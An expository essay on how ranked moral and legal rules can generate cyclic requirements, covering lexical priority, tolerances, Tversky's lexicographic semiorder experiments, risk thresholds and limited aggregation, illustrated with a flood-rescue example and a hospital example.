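# Cyclic requirements from ranked rules

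## Ranked rules, option sets and cycles of requirements

Cyclic requirements are sets of demands that run in a circle. The smallest has three lines:

- With only A and B open to her, the agent must do A.
- With only B and C open to her, she must do B.
- With only C and A open to her, she must do C.

An agent who meets these choices on three separate days can obey all three lines. If A, B and C are all open on the same day, then whichever she chooses, one of the lines puts another act ahead of it. Cycles like this occur in ethics, law and the logic of commands. A common source is the practice of ranking rules by strength, which is meant to prevent confusion. For example, a constitution outranks a statute, which outranks a by-law, and many people hold that the duty not to kill outranks the duty to keep an appointment. Under such a ranking, a weaker rule counts only where the stronger one leaves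 the matter open.

Whether verdicts reached in this way rank the options from top to bottom without a cycle depends on how each rule compares the options. A simple condition guarantees that they do.

### Verdicts on pairs

An *option set*, or *menu*, is the collection of mutually exclusive acts open to an agent on one occasion. Loose descriptions can obscure whether acts are exclusive. For example, a person can get both a dog and a cat, so "getting a dog" and "getting a cat" do not form a menu, whereas "getting a dog and no cat" and "getting a cat and no dog" do.

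Act A is *required over* act B when, with only A and B available, the agent must do A. If neither act is required over the other, both are permitted. Katz and Sandroni (2016), in *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes*, likewise define a legal system as a function that takes a pair of options and returns the legal ones, and they stipulate that it always returns at least one. Since every pair therefore contains a permitted option, an agent can end up with nothing she may do only because of how the requirements on different pairs combine.

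In a *strict cycle*, as in the three lines above, A is required over B, B over C, and C over A. Longer cycles work the same way.

*Weak intransitivity* is milder than a strict cycle. A is permitted when the alternative is B, and B is permitted when the alternative is C, but A is forbidden when the alternative is C. (A strict cycle also fits this description, since a required act is also permitted, but the term is useful for cases in which at least one pair leaves the agent free to choose either act.) Katz and Sandroni show how naturally lawyers assume that this cannot happen. A defendant charged with negligence for choosing x over z finds two precedents, one clearing a person who chose x over y and another clearing a person who chose y over z. He will think he has a strong case for being cleared too. But his argument fails under weak intransitivity, because it works only if permission is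 transitive.

Both patterns can make a person's choices go in a circle, and Katz and Sandroni use the word "cycle" for both. They imagine a citizen with orderly preferences who never breaks the law. Suppose she likes A best, then B, then C, and the law is weakly intransitive, leaving her free to choose between A and B and between B and C but requiring C over A. She picks A over B, B over C and, because the law requires it, C over A. Her choices go in a circle although neither her preferences nor the law contains a strict cycle. If the law does contain a strict cycle, her choices go in a circle whatever she prefers.

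A *prohibition dilemma* is a situation in which every available act is forbidden. A strict cycle can produce one if there is a principle for moving from pairs to larger sets of options, but weak intransitivity among three options never does.

### Lexical priority

Economists and logicians developed most of the theory of ranked criteria for preferences, but its formal part carries over to requirements, which raise the same questions about circles and about whether anything is left to choose. Let the rules, from strongest to weakest, be R1, R2 and so on down to Rn. Each rule compares options, placing one above the other or rating the two equal. *Lexical priority* combines the rules as follows:

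A is required over B if and only if some rule Rk places A above B and every rule stronger than Rk rates A and B equal.

If all the rules rate A and B equal, both are permitted. The name comes from the lexicon, or dictionary, where the second letters of two words affect their order only if the first letters match. *Lexicographic decomposition of preferences* gives the same definition for two criteria and calls the result their lexicographic sum.

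The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) illustrates the procedure with a house purchase. Alice cares about cost first, then quality, then neighbourhood. Two houses both fit her budget and are both of poor quality, but only one is in a good neighbourhood. Neither cost nor quality separates them, so she prefers the one in the good neighbourhood. If the other house alone had fitted her budget, she would have preferred it regardless of neighbourhood. Under lexical priority, no advantage on a weaker criterion, however large, makes up for even the smallest disadvantage on a stronger one.

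That rigidity puts many people off, but the method has strong formal support. In *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002) proved that the lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preference relations that meets a set of natural conditions, similar to those the economist Kenneth Arrow set for combining voters' preferences. Anyone who accepts such conditions and wants to combine several rules into one verdict therefore has a reason to rank them.

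### Why complete rankings cannot cycle

A rule ranks the options *completely* if, for every pair, it ranks one option above the other or ranks the two as equal. It ranks them *transitively* if, whenever A is at least as high as B and B is at least as high as C, A is at least as high as C. Under a transitive rule, two options that each tie with B therefore also tie with each other.

If every rule ranks all the options completely and transitively, then so does their lexical combination. The proof takes four steps.

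1. *Every pair gets a verdict.* Take any A and B. If all the rules rate them equal, the combination rates them equal. Otherwise look for the strongest rule that separates them. It places one above the other, and lexical priority makes that placing final.
2. *Strict verdicts pass along a chain.* Suppose A comes out above B, and B above C. Some rule decided between A and B, and some rule, perhaps the same one, decided between B and C. Let K be the stronger of these deciding rules. Every rule stronger than K rates A equal to B and B equal to C, and therefore rates A equal to C. K itself puts A at least level with B and B at least level with C, with a strict lead in at least one of the two comparisons, so K puts A above C. K is thus the strongest rule that separates A from C, and the combination puts A above C.
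3. *Ties pass along a chain.* The combination rates A and B equal only if every rule does. A and B then stand at the same height under every rule, and any third option compares with one exactly as it compares with the other.
4. *No circle can close.* If A is above B and B is above C, then by step 2 A is above C, and so C is not above A. Applying step 2 repeatedly deals with longer chains.

Three acts scored on two rules make this concrete. The stronger rule counts lives saved, and the weaker rule counts promises kept.

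| Act | Lives saved (stronger rule) | Promises kept (weaker rule) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 4 |

A is required over B because it saves one more life, and B's nine promises don't affect the comparison. B is required over C because they save equally many lives and B keeps more promises. A is required over C, again because it saves one more life. The order is A, B, C, and changing the numbers cannot produce a cycle. If A were required over B, B over C, and C over A, each option would have to save at least as many lives as the one it beat, so all three would save the same number. Promises would then decide every pair, and A would have to keep more promises than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which is impossible.

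The result rules out weak intransitivity as well as strict cycles. With finitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking can be written as a single column of numbers, here 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, with the agent required to take the highest number on the menu and free to choose among equals. Katz and Sandroni call a legal system of this form *option-stratified*. Permission passes along any chain in such a system, since if A's number is at least B's and B's is at least C's, then A's is at least C's. They also prove the converse, that every legal system which is not option-stratified will send some law-abiding citizen's choices round in a circle. (Finiteness matters for the column of numbers, though not for the four-step proof. Gérard Debreu showed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mention, that a lexical ranking over bundles of two goods has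 no ordinary utility function. His case involves continuously varying amounts.)

Step 2 depends heavily on the transitivity of ties, as an example from the philosopher George Schumm shows, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reproduces. Someone is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She finds boxes 1 and 2 equally attractive except that box 1 has the nicer red ball. Boxes 2 and 3 differ only in green, where box 2 is nicer, and boxes 3 and 1 only in blue, where box 3 is nicer. She therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Ranking the colours does not help, because each pair differs in only one colour, and that colour decides the pair wherever it stands in the ranking. None of her colour comparisons is circular on its own, but each violates the condition on ties. For example, the red ball of box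 3 ties with both of the others, yet the red ball of box 1 beats that of box 2.

### Four departures

Ranked rules can produce cyclic requirements only if at least one rule is not a complete and transitive ranking of the options. Rules in ethics and law fail to be such rankings in four main ways.

- A rule with a *tolerance* ignores differences below a certain size, so that it can rate A equal to B and B equal to C while placing A above C, as in the psychologist Amos Tversky's model of choice, the lexicographic semiorder.
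- A *scope-limited rule* applies to some pairs of options and is silent on others, which leaves weaker rules to settle the pairs it does not reach.
- A rule that permits instead of requiring, a *prerogative*, can make an act permissible without counting in favour of it, and so it supplies no ranking of the options at all.
- A rule triggered by what other rules demand has no fixed ranking to contribute, because its own demand changes with theirs.

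The last of these, the triggered rule, produces a loop within a single situation, where one rule's demand activates another rule whose demand upsets the first. The problems with tolerances, limited scope and prerogatives appear instead when one compares verdicts across several option sets.

When the defect is a tolerance or limited scope, the defective rule's place in the ranking also matters. Suppose that only the weakest rule has a tolerance. If it places A above B and B above C, each lead exceeds the tolerance, so A's lead over C, which is their sum, does too. Strict cycles therefore cannot arise, though weak intransitivity can. The same holds if the weakest rule does not cover some pairs, provided that its strict verdicts are transitive. A strict cycle requires another rule below the defective one to decide the pairs that the defective rule wrongly treats as level or does not cover.

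### From pairs to larger sets

Verdicts on pairs do not by themselves settle what an agent may do when three or more acts are open. The usual principle for settling this is that an option is permitted if no available alternative is required over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the non-dominance connection and compares it with a stricter one, on which the agent must choose an option at least as good as every alternative. The two agree whenever every pair has a verdict. If some pairs are incomparable, the stricter connection may select nothing even when there is no cycle, which is a good reason to prefer non-dominance.

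Non-dominance forbids every option in a strict cycle. It forbids A because C is available and required over A, B because A is required over B, and C because B is required over C. The agent could have chosen without fault from any pair, but faces a prohibition dilemma when all three options are available.

In a finite menu, only a cycle of requirements can leave no option permitted. Suppose we start from any option and, whenever another option is required over the current one, move to that option. Without a cycle, we never return to an option we have left, so we must eventually stop because there are finitely many options. Nothing is required over the option where we stop, so it is permitted.

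With three options, all are forbidden only if the requirements form a strict cycle. Each option must have another required over it, and since there are only three pairs, every pair must yield a requirement and each must rule out a different option. Weak intransitivity always leaves at least one option permitted. If the agent is free to choose between A and B and between B and C, but C is required over A, then only A is forbidden when all three are available. Muñoz relies on this difference in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, a study of good deeds beyond the call of duty. He accepts weak intransitivity as a plain consequence of having prerogatives, and is relieved that his theory avoids cycles, which would leave an agent with "no undefeated option".

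A cycle within a large set of options need not be a problem, either. If an agent can also choose a fourth act, D, and none of A, B and C is required over it, then D is permitted. The cycle among the other three does no harm as long as D remains available. The danger is greatest when circumstances leave only the acts in the cycle.

### Sen's properties alpha, beta and gamma

The economist Amartya Sen studied how verdicts on different menus ought to hang together, and three of the conditions he discussed are useful for measuring the damage that each kind of intransitivity does. In terms of permission they are:

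- *Alpha*, or contraction consistency: an option permitted in a large set stays permitted when other options are removed. If a doctor may prescribe any of three drugs, she may still prescribe the first when the third runs out.
- *Beta*: if two options are both permitted in a set, then adding further options leaves both permitted or makes both forbidden. If two restaurants within walking distance are equally acceptable, the arrival of a car, which brings others within reach, cannot knock out just one of them.
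- *Gamma*: an option permitted in each of several sets is permitted in the set that combines them. If a traveller may take the train rather than the bus, and the train rather than the car, she may take the train when the bus and the car are both available.

Non-dominance satisfies both alpha and gamma. It satisfies alpha because if nothing in a set is required over an option, nothing in a smaller part of that set is either. It satisfies gamma because if nothing in either of two sets is required over an option, nothing in their union is. Muñoz points out that, provided some option is always permitted, alpha and gamma both hold exactly when the verdicts on pairs determine which options are permitted.

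Beta is a stronger demand, and weak intransitivity violates it. When only A and B are available, both are permitted. Adding C, which is required over A but not over B, rules out only A. Given alpha, gamma and the assumption that something is always permitted, beta amounts to the principle that whatever is required over one of two freely interchangeable options is required over the other. Muñoz does not think giving up beta is a great loss. Two acts may both be permitted for different reasons, one because it does more good and the other because it spares the agent a serious harm, so there is no reason to expect the same rivals to defeat both. This seems right for prerogatives, since beta is plausible when "both permitted" means "equally good" but much less so when it means only that neither is required over the other.

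A strict cycle is more damaging. Suppose someone insists, against non-dominance, that the agent must be allowed to do something when A, B and C are all available. If the permitted act is A, removing B leaves only A and C. C is required over A, so A goes from permitted to forbidden because an unrelated option disappeared, which violates alpha. The same happens if the permitted act is B (remove C) or C (remove A). Katz and Sandroni draw the equivalent conclusion about a citizen's choices. Once her choices from the pairs form a cycle, no choice from the full set is consistent with them. Their standard of consistency is an economists' axiom known as WARP, which Sen showed to be equivalent to alpha and beta together. A strict cycle therefore leads to either a prohibition dilemma or the loss of alpha, unless one revises a verdict on some pair, as several of the repairs proposed for particular cases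 do.

Some methods of applying ranked rules implicitly give up alpha. Houy and Tadenuma (2009), in *Lexicographic compositions of multiple criteria for decision making*, distinguish two procedures. One combines the criteria into a single relation on pairs and then looks for undefeated options, which is the procedure followed so far. The other keeps the options that are undefeated on the strongest criterion, applies the next criterion only to those options, and continues down the list. The two procedures give the same result when every criterion is a complete and transitive ranking.

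The two procedures give different results for the boxes of ornaments. Red ranks first, then green, then blue. The filter eliminates box 2 at the red stage because box 1 has the nicer red ball. Boxes 1 and 3 tie on green, and box 3 wins on blue, so filtering selects box 3, whereas the first procedure found no answer. But if box 1 is removed, the filter selects box 2, because boxes 2 and 3 tie on red and box 2 has the nicer green ball. This violates alpha, since box 3 is selected from all three boxes but rejected when only boxes 2 and 3 are available.

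Muñoz finds alpha hard to give up, and approvingly quotes Bertil Tungodden and Peter Vallentyne, who ask why an option that wins against two rivals together would not win against one of them alone. But the literature on choice contains counterexamples. In one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Erna is a dinner guest who may have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. One can reply that taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two, so taking the apple is not the same option in both menus. The encyclopedia warns that this reply, used freely, would protect alpha from every possible counterexample and so leave it without content. *Rational choice* judges a person's choices by where a sequence of decisions can lead her, as in the "money pump", where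 someone with cyclic preferences pays for trade after trade and ends up where she began. The constraints it derives on rational choice include neither alpha nor beta.

Erna's case is convincing because we can explain it: the orange changes what taking the apple amounts to, and that affects whether taking it is polite. A defender of cyclic requirements who gives up alpha needs the same kind of explanation of how the presence of B makes A acceptable, even though C is still available and would be required over A if B were absent.

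## A rescuer whose own safety comes first, within a tolerance

Two ranked rules are enough to produce a strict cycle if the stronger one ignores small differences. Suppose a rescuer has three ways to reach people stranded by a flood, and time for only one.

| Plan | Rescuer's risk of death | People saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 3 |
| B | 2% | 2 |
| C | 1% | 1 |

Her service puts the rescuer's own safety first. She must take the plan that is safer for her, except that differences in risk of up to one percentage point do not count. Where safety does not separate two plans, she must take the one that saves more people. The pairs come out as follows:

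- *A or B.* The risks differ by one point, which is within the tolerance, so the number of people saved decides. A saves one more, and A is required over B.
- *B or C.* The risks again differ by one point. B saves one more, and B is required over C.
- *C or A.* The risks differ by two points, so safety decides. C is required over A, and would be however many people A saved.

If all three plans are open, each has another required over it, and the rescuer faces a prohibition dilemma. Staying on the bank does not get her out of it. Staying put carries no risk and saves nobody, so it is required over A and B, which are more than one point riskier. But C is only one point riskier than staying put, and it saves someone, so C is required over staying put. All four options are then forbidden. (Applying the safety rule to the three plans together, and then counting lives among those left, would select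 B, a method that comes up again among the repairs.)

The cycle arises because "equally safe" holds between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. The example also treats safety as a duty, as an employer might. If the rescuer were allowed but not required to protect herself, she could choose either plan when only A and C were available, and there would be no strict cycle.

### Why ignore small differences

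Without a tolerance, even the smallest difference in risk overrides the duty to save. If one plan carries a 1% risk and saves one person, and another carries a 1.001% risk and saves a hundred, the rescuer must choose the first. She would have to leave ninety-nine more people to drown to spare herself an extra risk of one in 100,000. Real plans hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the duty to save would hardly ever apply.

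In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), Martin Smith describes the same difficulty with a more trivial good. Many people think that no number of mild headaches could justify a death, yet most of us would drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, knowing that the drive could kill someone. Smith points out that a strict ranking of lives over headaches seems to forbid the trip.

Another reason for a tolerance is that estimates are rough. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores are within three points of each other, the employer treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. This is sensible for any one pair, but rough estimates are a weaker reason for a tolerance than they seem, because failing to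 detect a difference between two plans doesn't show that they are equal. If the rescuer is confident that A is riskier than C, she knows that at least one of the steps, from C to B or from B to A, increases the risk.

Choosing a different tolerance does not help. A tolerance of two points would remove the cycle among A, B and C, since A would be required over both of the others, but three plans with risks of 1%, 3% and 5% would bring it back. In general, if the tolerance is *t*, plans with risks *r*, *r* + *t* and *r* + 2*t* that save one, two and three people form a cycle. The following claims therefore cannot all be true:

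- A risk difference no larger than *t* never overrides the saving of an additional person.
- Some larger difference in risk overrides the saving of any number of people.
- Requirements never run in a circle.

Given the first claim, we can construct a series of plans, each slightly riskier than the previous one and saving one more person, so that each plan is required over the previous one. If the series is long enough, the second claim makes the safest plan required over the riskiest. Anyone who keeps the third claim has to give up one of the other two.

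### Tversky's lexicographic semiorder

Amos Tversky called the rescuer's kind of rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. In a semiorder, one thing counts as greater than another only if the difference is large enough to notice. The rule puts a semiorder first in a lexical ranking. With two dimensions and a threshold ε, an agent following the rule chooses the option that is higher on dimension I if the options differ by more than ε on that dimension, and otherwise chooses the option that is higher on dimension II.

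Tversky showed that this leads to a cycle with three options:

| Option | Dimension I | Dimension II |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

The rule selects x over y and y over z on dimension II, and z over x on dimension I. If dimension I is safety and dimension II is lives saved, x, y and z correspond to the rescuer's plans A, B and C.

To see whether people really choose like this, Tversky built five gambles in which the chance of winning rose as the prize fell:

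| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart.

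Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and only the eight who showed roughly the expected pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions they chose between the gambles in each pair twenty times, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

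People do not always repeat their choices, so Tversky tested a statistical version of transitivity called weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, also chooses a over c at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated this condition, five of them by enough for Tversky to reject it at the 5% significance level. The corresponding test rejected the lexicographic semiorder for only one student.

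The circular pattern depended heavily on spacing. Tversky gave 36 other students the same gambles and two altered sets. Thirteen students showed the pattern with the original set, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together. In a separate experiment, Tversky described imaginary college applicants by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Among the fifteen students selected for that test, about 31% of the triples of applicants produced circular choices, compared with about 20% expected from transitive choosers who sometimes vary their answers.

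None of the students in the applicant experiment realised that their choices were circular, and a few firmly denied it. One, on seeing the record, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the lexicographic semiorder a reasonable way to choose after hearing it explained. Perhaps the most useful finding for the rescuer's case is that a person can find the rule sensible each time they apply it without noticing that it makes their choices among three options circular.

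### How common are such cycles in people?

Tversky picked the eight students because they looked likely to choose in circles, and did not test the other ten further. The experiment was designed to find out whether reliable cycles are possible, and it cannot be used to estimate how many people have them. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's significance test in 1985. Their corrected test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for only one of the eight students, though later, more accurate methods reject it for three.

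A deeper objection is that someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment can still appear to choose in a circle. Suppose a person ranks three gambles in the order a, b, c on a third of days, b, c, a on another third, and c, a, b on the rest. Over many days, this person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a two-thirds of the time each, so the averages form a cycle. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the long controversy over Tversky's conclusion to a related gap in the analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order.

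In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference was lacking. Their test allows preferences to change as long as they remain transitive. Ranyard and colleagues report that such preferences fitted the choices of at least six of Tversky's eight students. Birnbaum (2010) found that the lexicographic semiorder itself fits few people's choices between gambles.

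But some evidence of cycles remains. Ranyard and colleagues reviewed four replications that used Tversky's gambles, adjusted for currency and inflation. They report strong statistical evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than a fifth of the participants, and against the hypothesis of changing but orderly preferences for about a quarter. On balance, a minority of people seem to choose in circles when an experimenter spaces the options to bring this out. The size of that minority doesn't affect the rescuer's rules, which form a cycle whether or not anyone follows them.

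### Lexical priority under risk

Philosophers have debated for some time whether any lexical priority can survive contact with risk. Michael Huemer argues that it cannot. Suppose some duty, such as the duty not to punish the innocent, outranks any amount of good. Huemer asks how likely a breach has to be before the duty takes over, and finds every answer unacceptable:

- *Any chance at all.* Courts could then never punish anyone, since every defendant might be innocent.
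- *Only certainty.* The duty would then never apply, since nothing is quite certain.
- *Anything above a threshold.* Suppose courts may punish people who are at least 95% likely to be guilty, and two defendants are each 96% likely to be guilty. Each punishment is permissible. But if the cases are independent, there is a 7.84% chance that at least one of the two is innocent, so punishing both, considered as a single act, is not permissible.

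Huemer's threshold problem and the rescuer's cycle both arise because small risks add up, but Huemer's agent performs all the acts together, while the rescuer can perform only one. Huemer proposes abandoning lexical priority, which would stop the cycle if whatever replaced it ranked the plans on a single scale.

*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) defends lexical priority instead. On this account, an agent scores each act separately on each consideration, using the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes, and then ranks the acts lexically by these scores. To keep tiny risks from deciding everything, the agent leaves out any possibility that is sufficiently improbable compared with the most probable alternative. In one example, an official considers a higher speed limit for self-driving cars, which would please passengers. Pedestrians would almost certainly be careful,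 but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they would be careless, with terrible results. Safety requires keeping the old limit if the official counts that chance, but she may raise it if she leaves out possibilities with odds below 1 to 99, as Lee-Stronach suggests for illustration.

Lee-Stronach replies that the conflicting verdicts about combined acts come from two different descriptions of the decision. A moral theory must specify whether the relevant risk is the risk to each identified person or the risk that at least one person is harmed. Once this is specified, the agent faces one well-defined problem, and the threshold leaves her a consistent set of possibilities to consider.

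A threshold of this sort would stop the rescuer's cycle, because it applies to the risk of each plan and not to the difference between two plans. The order depends on where the threshold lies, but there is always an order:

| Risks the rescuer ignores | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| None | C, B, A |
| Below 2.5% | B, C, A |
| Below 3.5% | A, B, C |

In the middle row, B and C both count as safe, so B wins by saving more people, and A comes last because its risk still counts.

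This only works if the threshold is the same for all three pairs. Lee-Stronach allows it to vary with the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available. If the threshold were 3.5% when the rescuer compared A with B or B with C, but 2% when she compared A with C, the original cycle would return. Three plans for the same flood share most of these circumstances, so the threshold would probably stay the same, but this is an extra assumption.

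The threshold also brings back part of the problem the tolerance was meant to solve, because it removes the cycle by letting small differences in risk sometimes decide between plans. If the rescuer ignores risks below 2.5%, she must prefer a plan with a 2.4% risk that saves one person to a plan with a 2.6% risk that saves a hundred. Above the threshold, the smallest difference in risk still overrides any number of lives.

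Smith accepts the general approach but objects to measuring negligible risks by probability alone. Suppose an agent may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million, and offers a friend a pill from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned. The chance of poisoning is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, so if the agent treats each pill as a separate outcome, she can ignore them all. The rescuer could do the same by dividing her 3% risk of drowning into a separate risk for each minute. Lee-Stronach's use of relative odds prevents the agent from ignoring every outcome at once, but Smith shows that finer descriptions can still change which risks she may ignore.

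Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently *abnormal*, meaning that they would need special explanation if they happened. Smith calls this measure *normic* risk. A fatal crash on a short, sober drive would need such an explanation, but drawing a poisoned pill at random from the pile would not, however many harmless pills the pile contains. If an outcome is normal, dividing it into smaller outcomes cannot make all of them abnormal. The remaining outcomes keep their relative probabilities, and the agent scores and ranks each act as before.

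The rescuer's ranking would then depend on how dangerous the river is. If it is so violent that drowning would be unsurprising, all three risks count and the order is C, B, A. If only a freak accident could kill her on any of the plans, she may ignore all three risks and choose A. With a fixed standard of abnormality, no cycle arises in either case, because each plan again receives its own score. Smith holds only that the agent *may* ignore abnormal outcomes, and leaves open whether she may also count them. If she may do either, one plan is required over another only if it ranks higher on both calculations. Neither calculation can produce a cycle, so the verdicts common to both cannot form one.

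Smith acknowledges the troubling consequence that a rescuer might be entitled to ignore a substantial chance of death, since an outcome can be both probable and abnormal. Smith suggests a stricter standard when the stakes are high but leaves a full treatment for later work.

### Vague tolerances and smooth trade-offs

The cycle would arise even without a sharp line at one percentage point. This matters because nobody really thinks that a difference of 1.0 points is negligible and a difference of 1.1 points decisive. Suppose we are sure only that half a point is negligible and that two points are decisive, and unsure about everything in between. Take five plans with risks of 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3% that save one, two, three, four and five people. Each plan after the first is clearly required over the slightly safer one before it, and the safest is clearly required over the riskiest. No step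 in this cycle depends on a difference we are unsure about. If one point is a borderline case, it may be unclear whether A, B and C form a cycle, but a longer series of plans like this one still will.

A more radical change is to drop the tolerance and weigh every difference in risk against the difference in lives saved. This can still produce the same cycle, even though no difference is ignored and the weight given to risk changes smoothly. Let each additional person saved count for 1, and let a risk difference of *d* percentage points count for 0.6*d*², so that large differences matter disproportionately. A beats B because one life (1) outweighs one point of risk (0.6), and B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because two points of risk (2.4) outweigh two lives (2).

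Tversky studied weighing of this kind, in which a continuous, increasing function determines how much a difference on each dimension counts and the chooser adds up the results. He proved that with two dimensions, cycles are impossible only if the same function applies to both, apart from a change of units. With three or more, they are impossible only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. There is some evidence that people weigh differences gradually. Ranyard and colleagues found that for about a fifth of the participants they analysed, a model of gradual weighing that allows circular choices fitted significantly better than one with a sharp threshold.

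A constant exchange rate between risk and lives avoids cycles. If one percentage point of risk always counts for as much as *w* lives, each plan has its own score, which is the number of lives it saves minus *w* times its risk in points. The order is A, B, C if *w* is less than 1 and C, B, A if it is more. But safety then no longer has priority, because however high the rate is, saving enough additional lives outweighs the added risk. If *w* is 1,000, for example, the rescuer must accept an extra point of risk to save 1,001 more people.

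Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, look for a middle way within orthodox expected utility theory, which ranks acts by a single probability-weighted score. In the version that Lee-Stronach sets out, each additional unit of the lesser good adds less than the one before, so that the total approaches the value of the greater good but never reaches it. For the rescuer, we might value her own life at 10, the first person saved at 5, the second at 2.5, the third at 1.25, and so on. Each point of risk then costs her 0.1. The plans score as follows:

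- A: 8.75 − 0.3 = 8.45
- B: 7.5 − 0.2 = 7.3
- C: 5 − 0.1 = 4.9

There is no cycle, and no number of people saved could require her to accept certain death. But her safety does not have priority at ordinary levels of risk, where A wins easily. Her safety wins again only when many people are already safe. Saving a seventh person adds less than 0.08, too little to justify another point of risk.

Smith objects that this approach values different people's wellbeing differently, even though the seventh person in the flood has as much to lose as the first. The objection is more serious here than it is for headaches, because the goods that lose value are people's lives.

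## One life against many lesser injuries

Suppose a hospital can do only one of three things: save one person from death, save 1,000 people from each losing a leg, or save 1,000,000 people from each losing a finger. *Limited aggregation* is the view that less serious claims to help can together outweigh a more serious one, but only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. A more serious claim outranks any number of claims that fall too far below it. Suppose also that losing a leg is close enough to dying, and losing a finger is close enough to losing a leg, but losing a finger is not close enough to dying.

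In this illustration, a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to keep a leg has a strength of 10, and a claim to keep a finger has a strength of 1. A claim counts against a stronger one only if it is at least a twentieth as strong.

| Pair | Strength of the claims that count | The hospital must save |
|---|---|---|
| Life or legs | 100 against 10,000 | the legs |
| Legs or fingers | 10,000 against 1,000,000 | the fingers |
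| Fingers or life | 0 against 100 | the life |

This is a strict cycle. It arises in the same way as the flood rescuer's, except that the tolerance is now a ratio. The stronger rule is to meet the gravest claim, and the weaker rule is to meet the greatest total.

Choosing other injuries would not avoid the problem. If losing a finger seems trivial beside losing a leg, the loss of a hand can be put between them, with enough people facing each injury to outweigh the group before it. This produces a longer cycle. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, considers the one way out, a gap in the scale of injuries that no chain of close-enough claims can cross. Two injuries on either side of the gap could be almost equally bad, yet no number of the lesser would outweigh one of the graver. Mann doubts that a view with such a gap would still be limited aggregation.

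### Which claims are close enough

F. M. Kamm's version is the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, which leaves some gains and losses out of a decision because others have so much more at stake. If a doctor can save either of two dying people, and saving one would also cure a bystander's sore throat, the cure should not settle which to save. Kamm's reason is respect for the person with most to lose. Tomlin (2017) reports in *On Limited Aggregation* that she thinks it disrespectful to let someone die to help people facing paraplegia, but not to help people facing quadriplegia. On that view, losing one leg might not count against a life, in which case the cycle would need graver injuries in the middle.

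Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his version *Aggregate Relevant Claims*. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is *relevant* if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. On this view, the agent should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) uses a test of permissible partiality to decide which claims are strong enough to be relevant. A claim passes if the person who has it could put it ahead of the strongest competing claim while caring about her own interests as much as morality allows. Someone may use her own resources to prevent her paraplegia, even if those resources could have cured a dying stranger, but she may not do so to prevent a headache. Even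 from her own permissible point of view, the person with the headache would have to agree that the stranger's life comes first, so there is no conflict left to settle.

The test also shows why closeness is not transitive. Suppose morality permits people to give their own interests up to twenty times the weight of a stranger's. My leg then counts for 200 against your life at 100, and my finger counts for 20 against your leg at 10. But my finger counts for only 20 against your life at 100. Any limited permission to favour oneself has this result if the steps between harms are small enough. If morality permitted no partiality, a claim would be relevant only if it were at least as strong as its rivals, so the gravest claim would always win and the cycle would disappear.

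Many people seem to share the verdicts that motivate the view. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% said that some number of paraplegias would outweigh one death but no number of mild headaches would. Another 31% thought that neither could outweigh a death, and 4% thought that both could. The sample is far from representative, as Voorhoeve says, and the questions concerned pairs, so the answers don't show what these people would do with three groups.

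### Choosing among all three

If the hospital can save the life, the legs or the fingers, Voorhoeve compares each claim with the strongest competing claim among all the options. The claims to fingers are too weak to count against the life, so the remaining comparison is 10,000 for the legs against 100 for the life, and the hospital must save the legs. Voorhoeve gives the same verdict for one death, 1,000 cases of paraplegia and a billion severed fingers.

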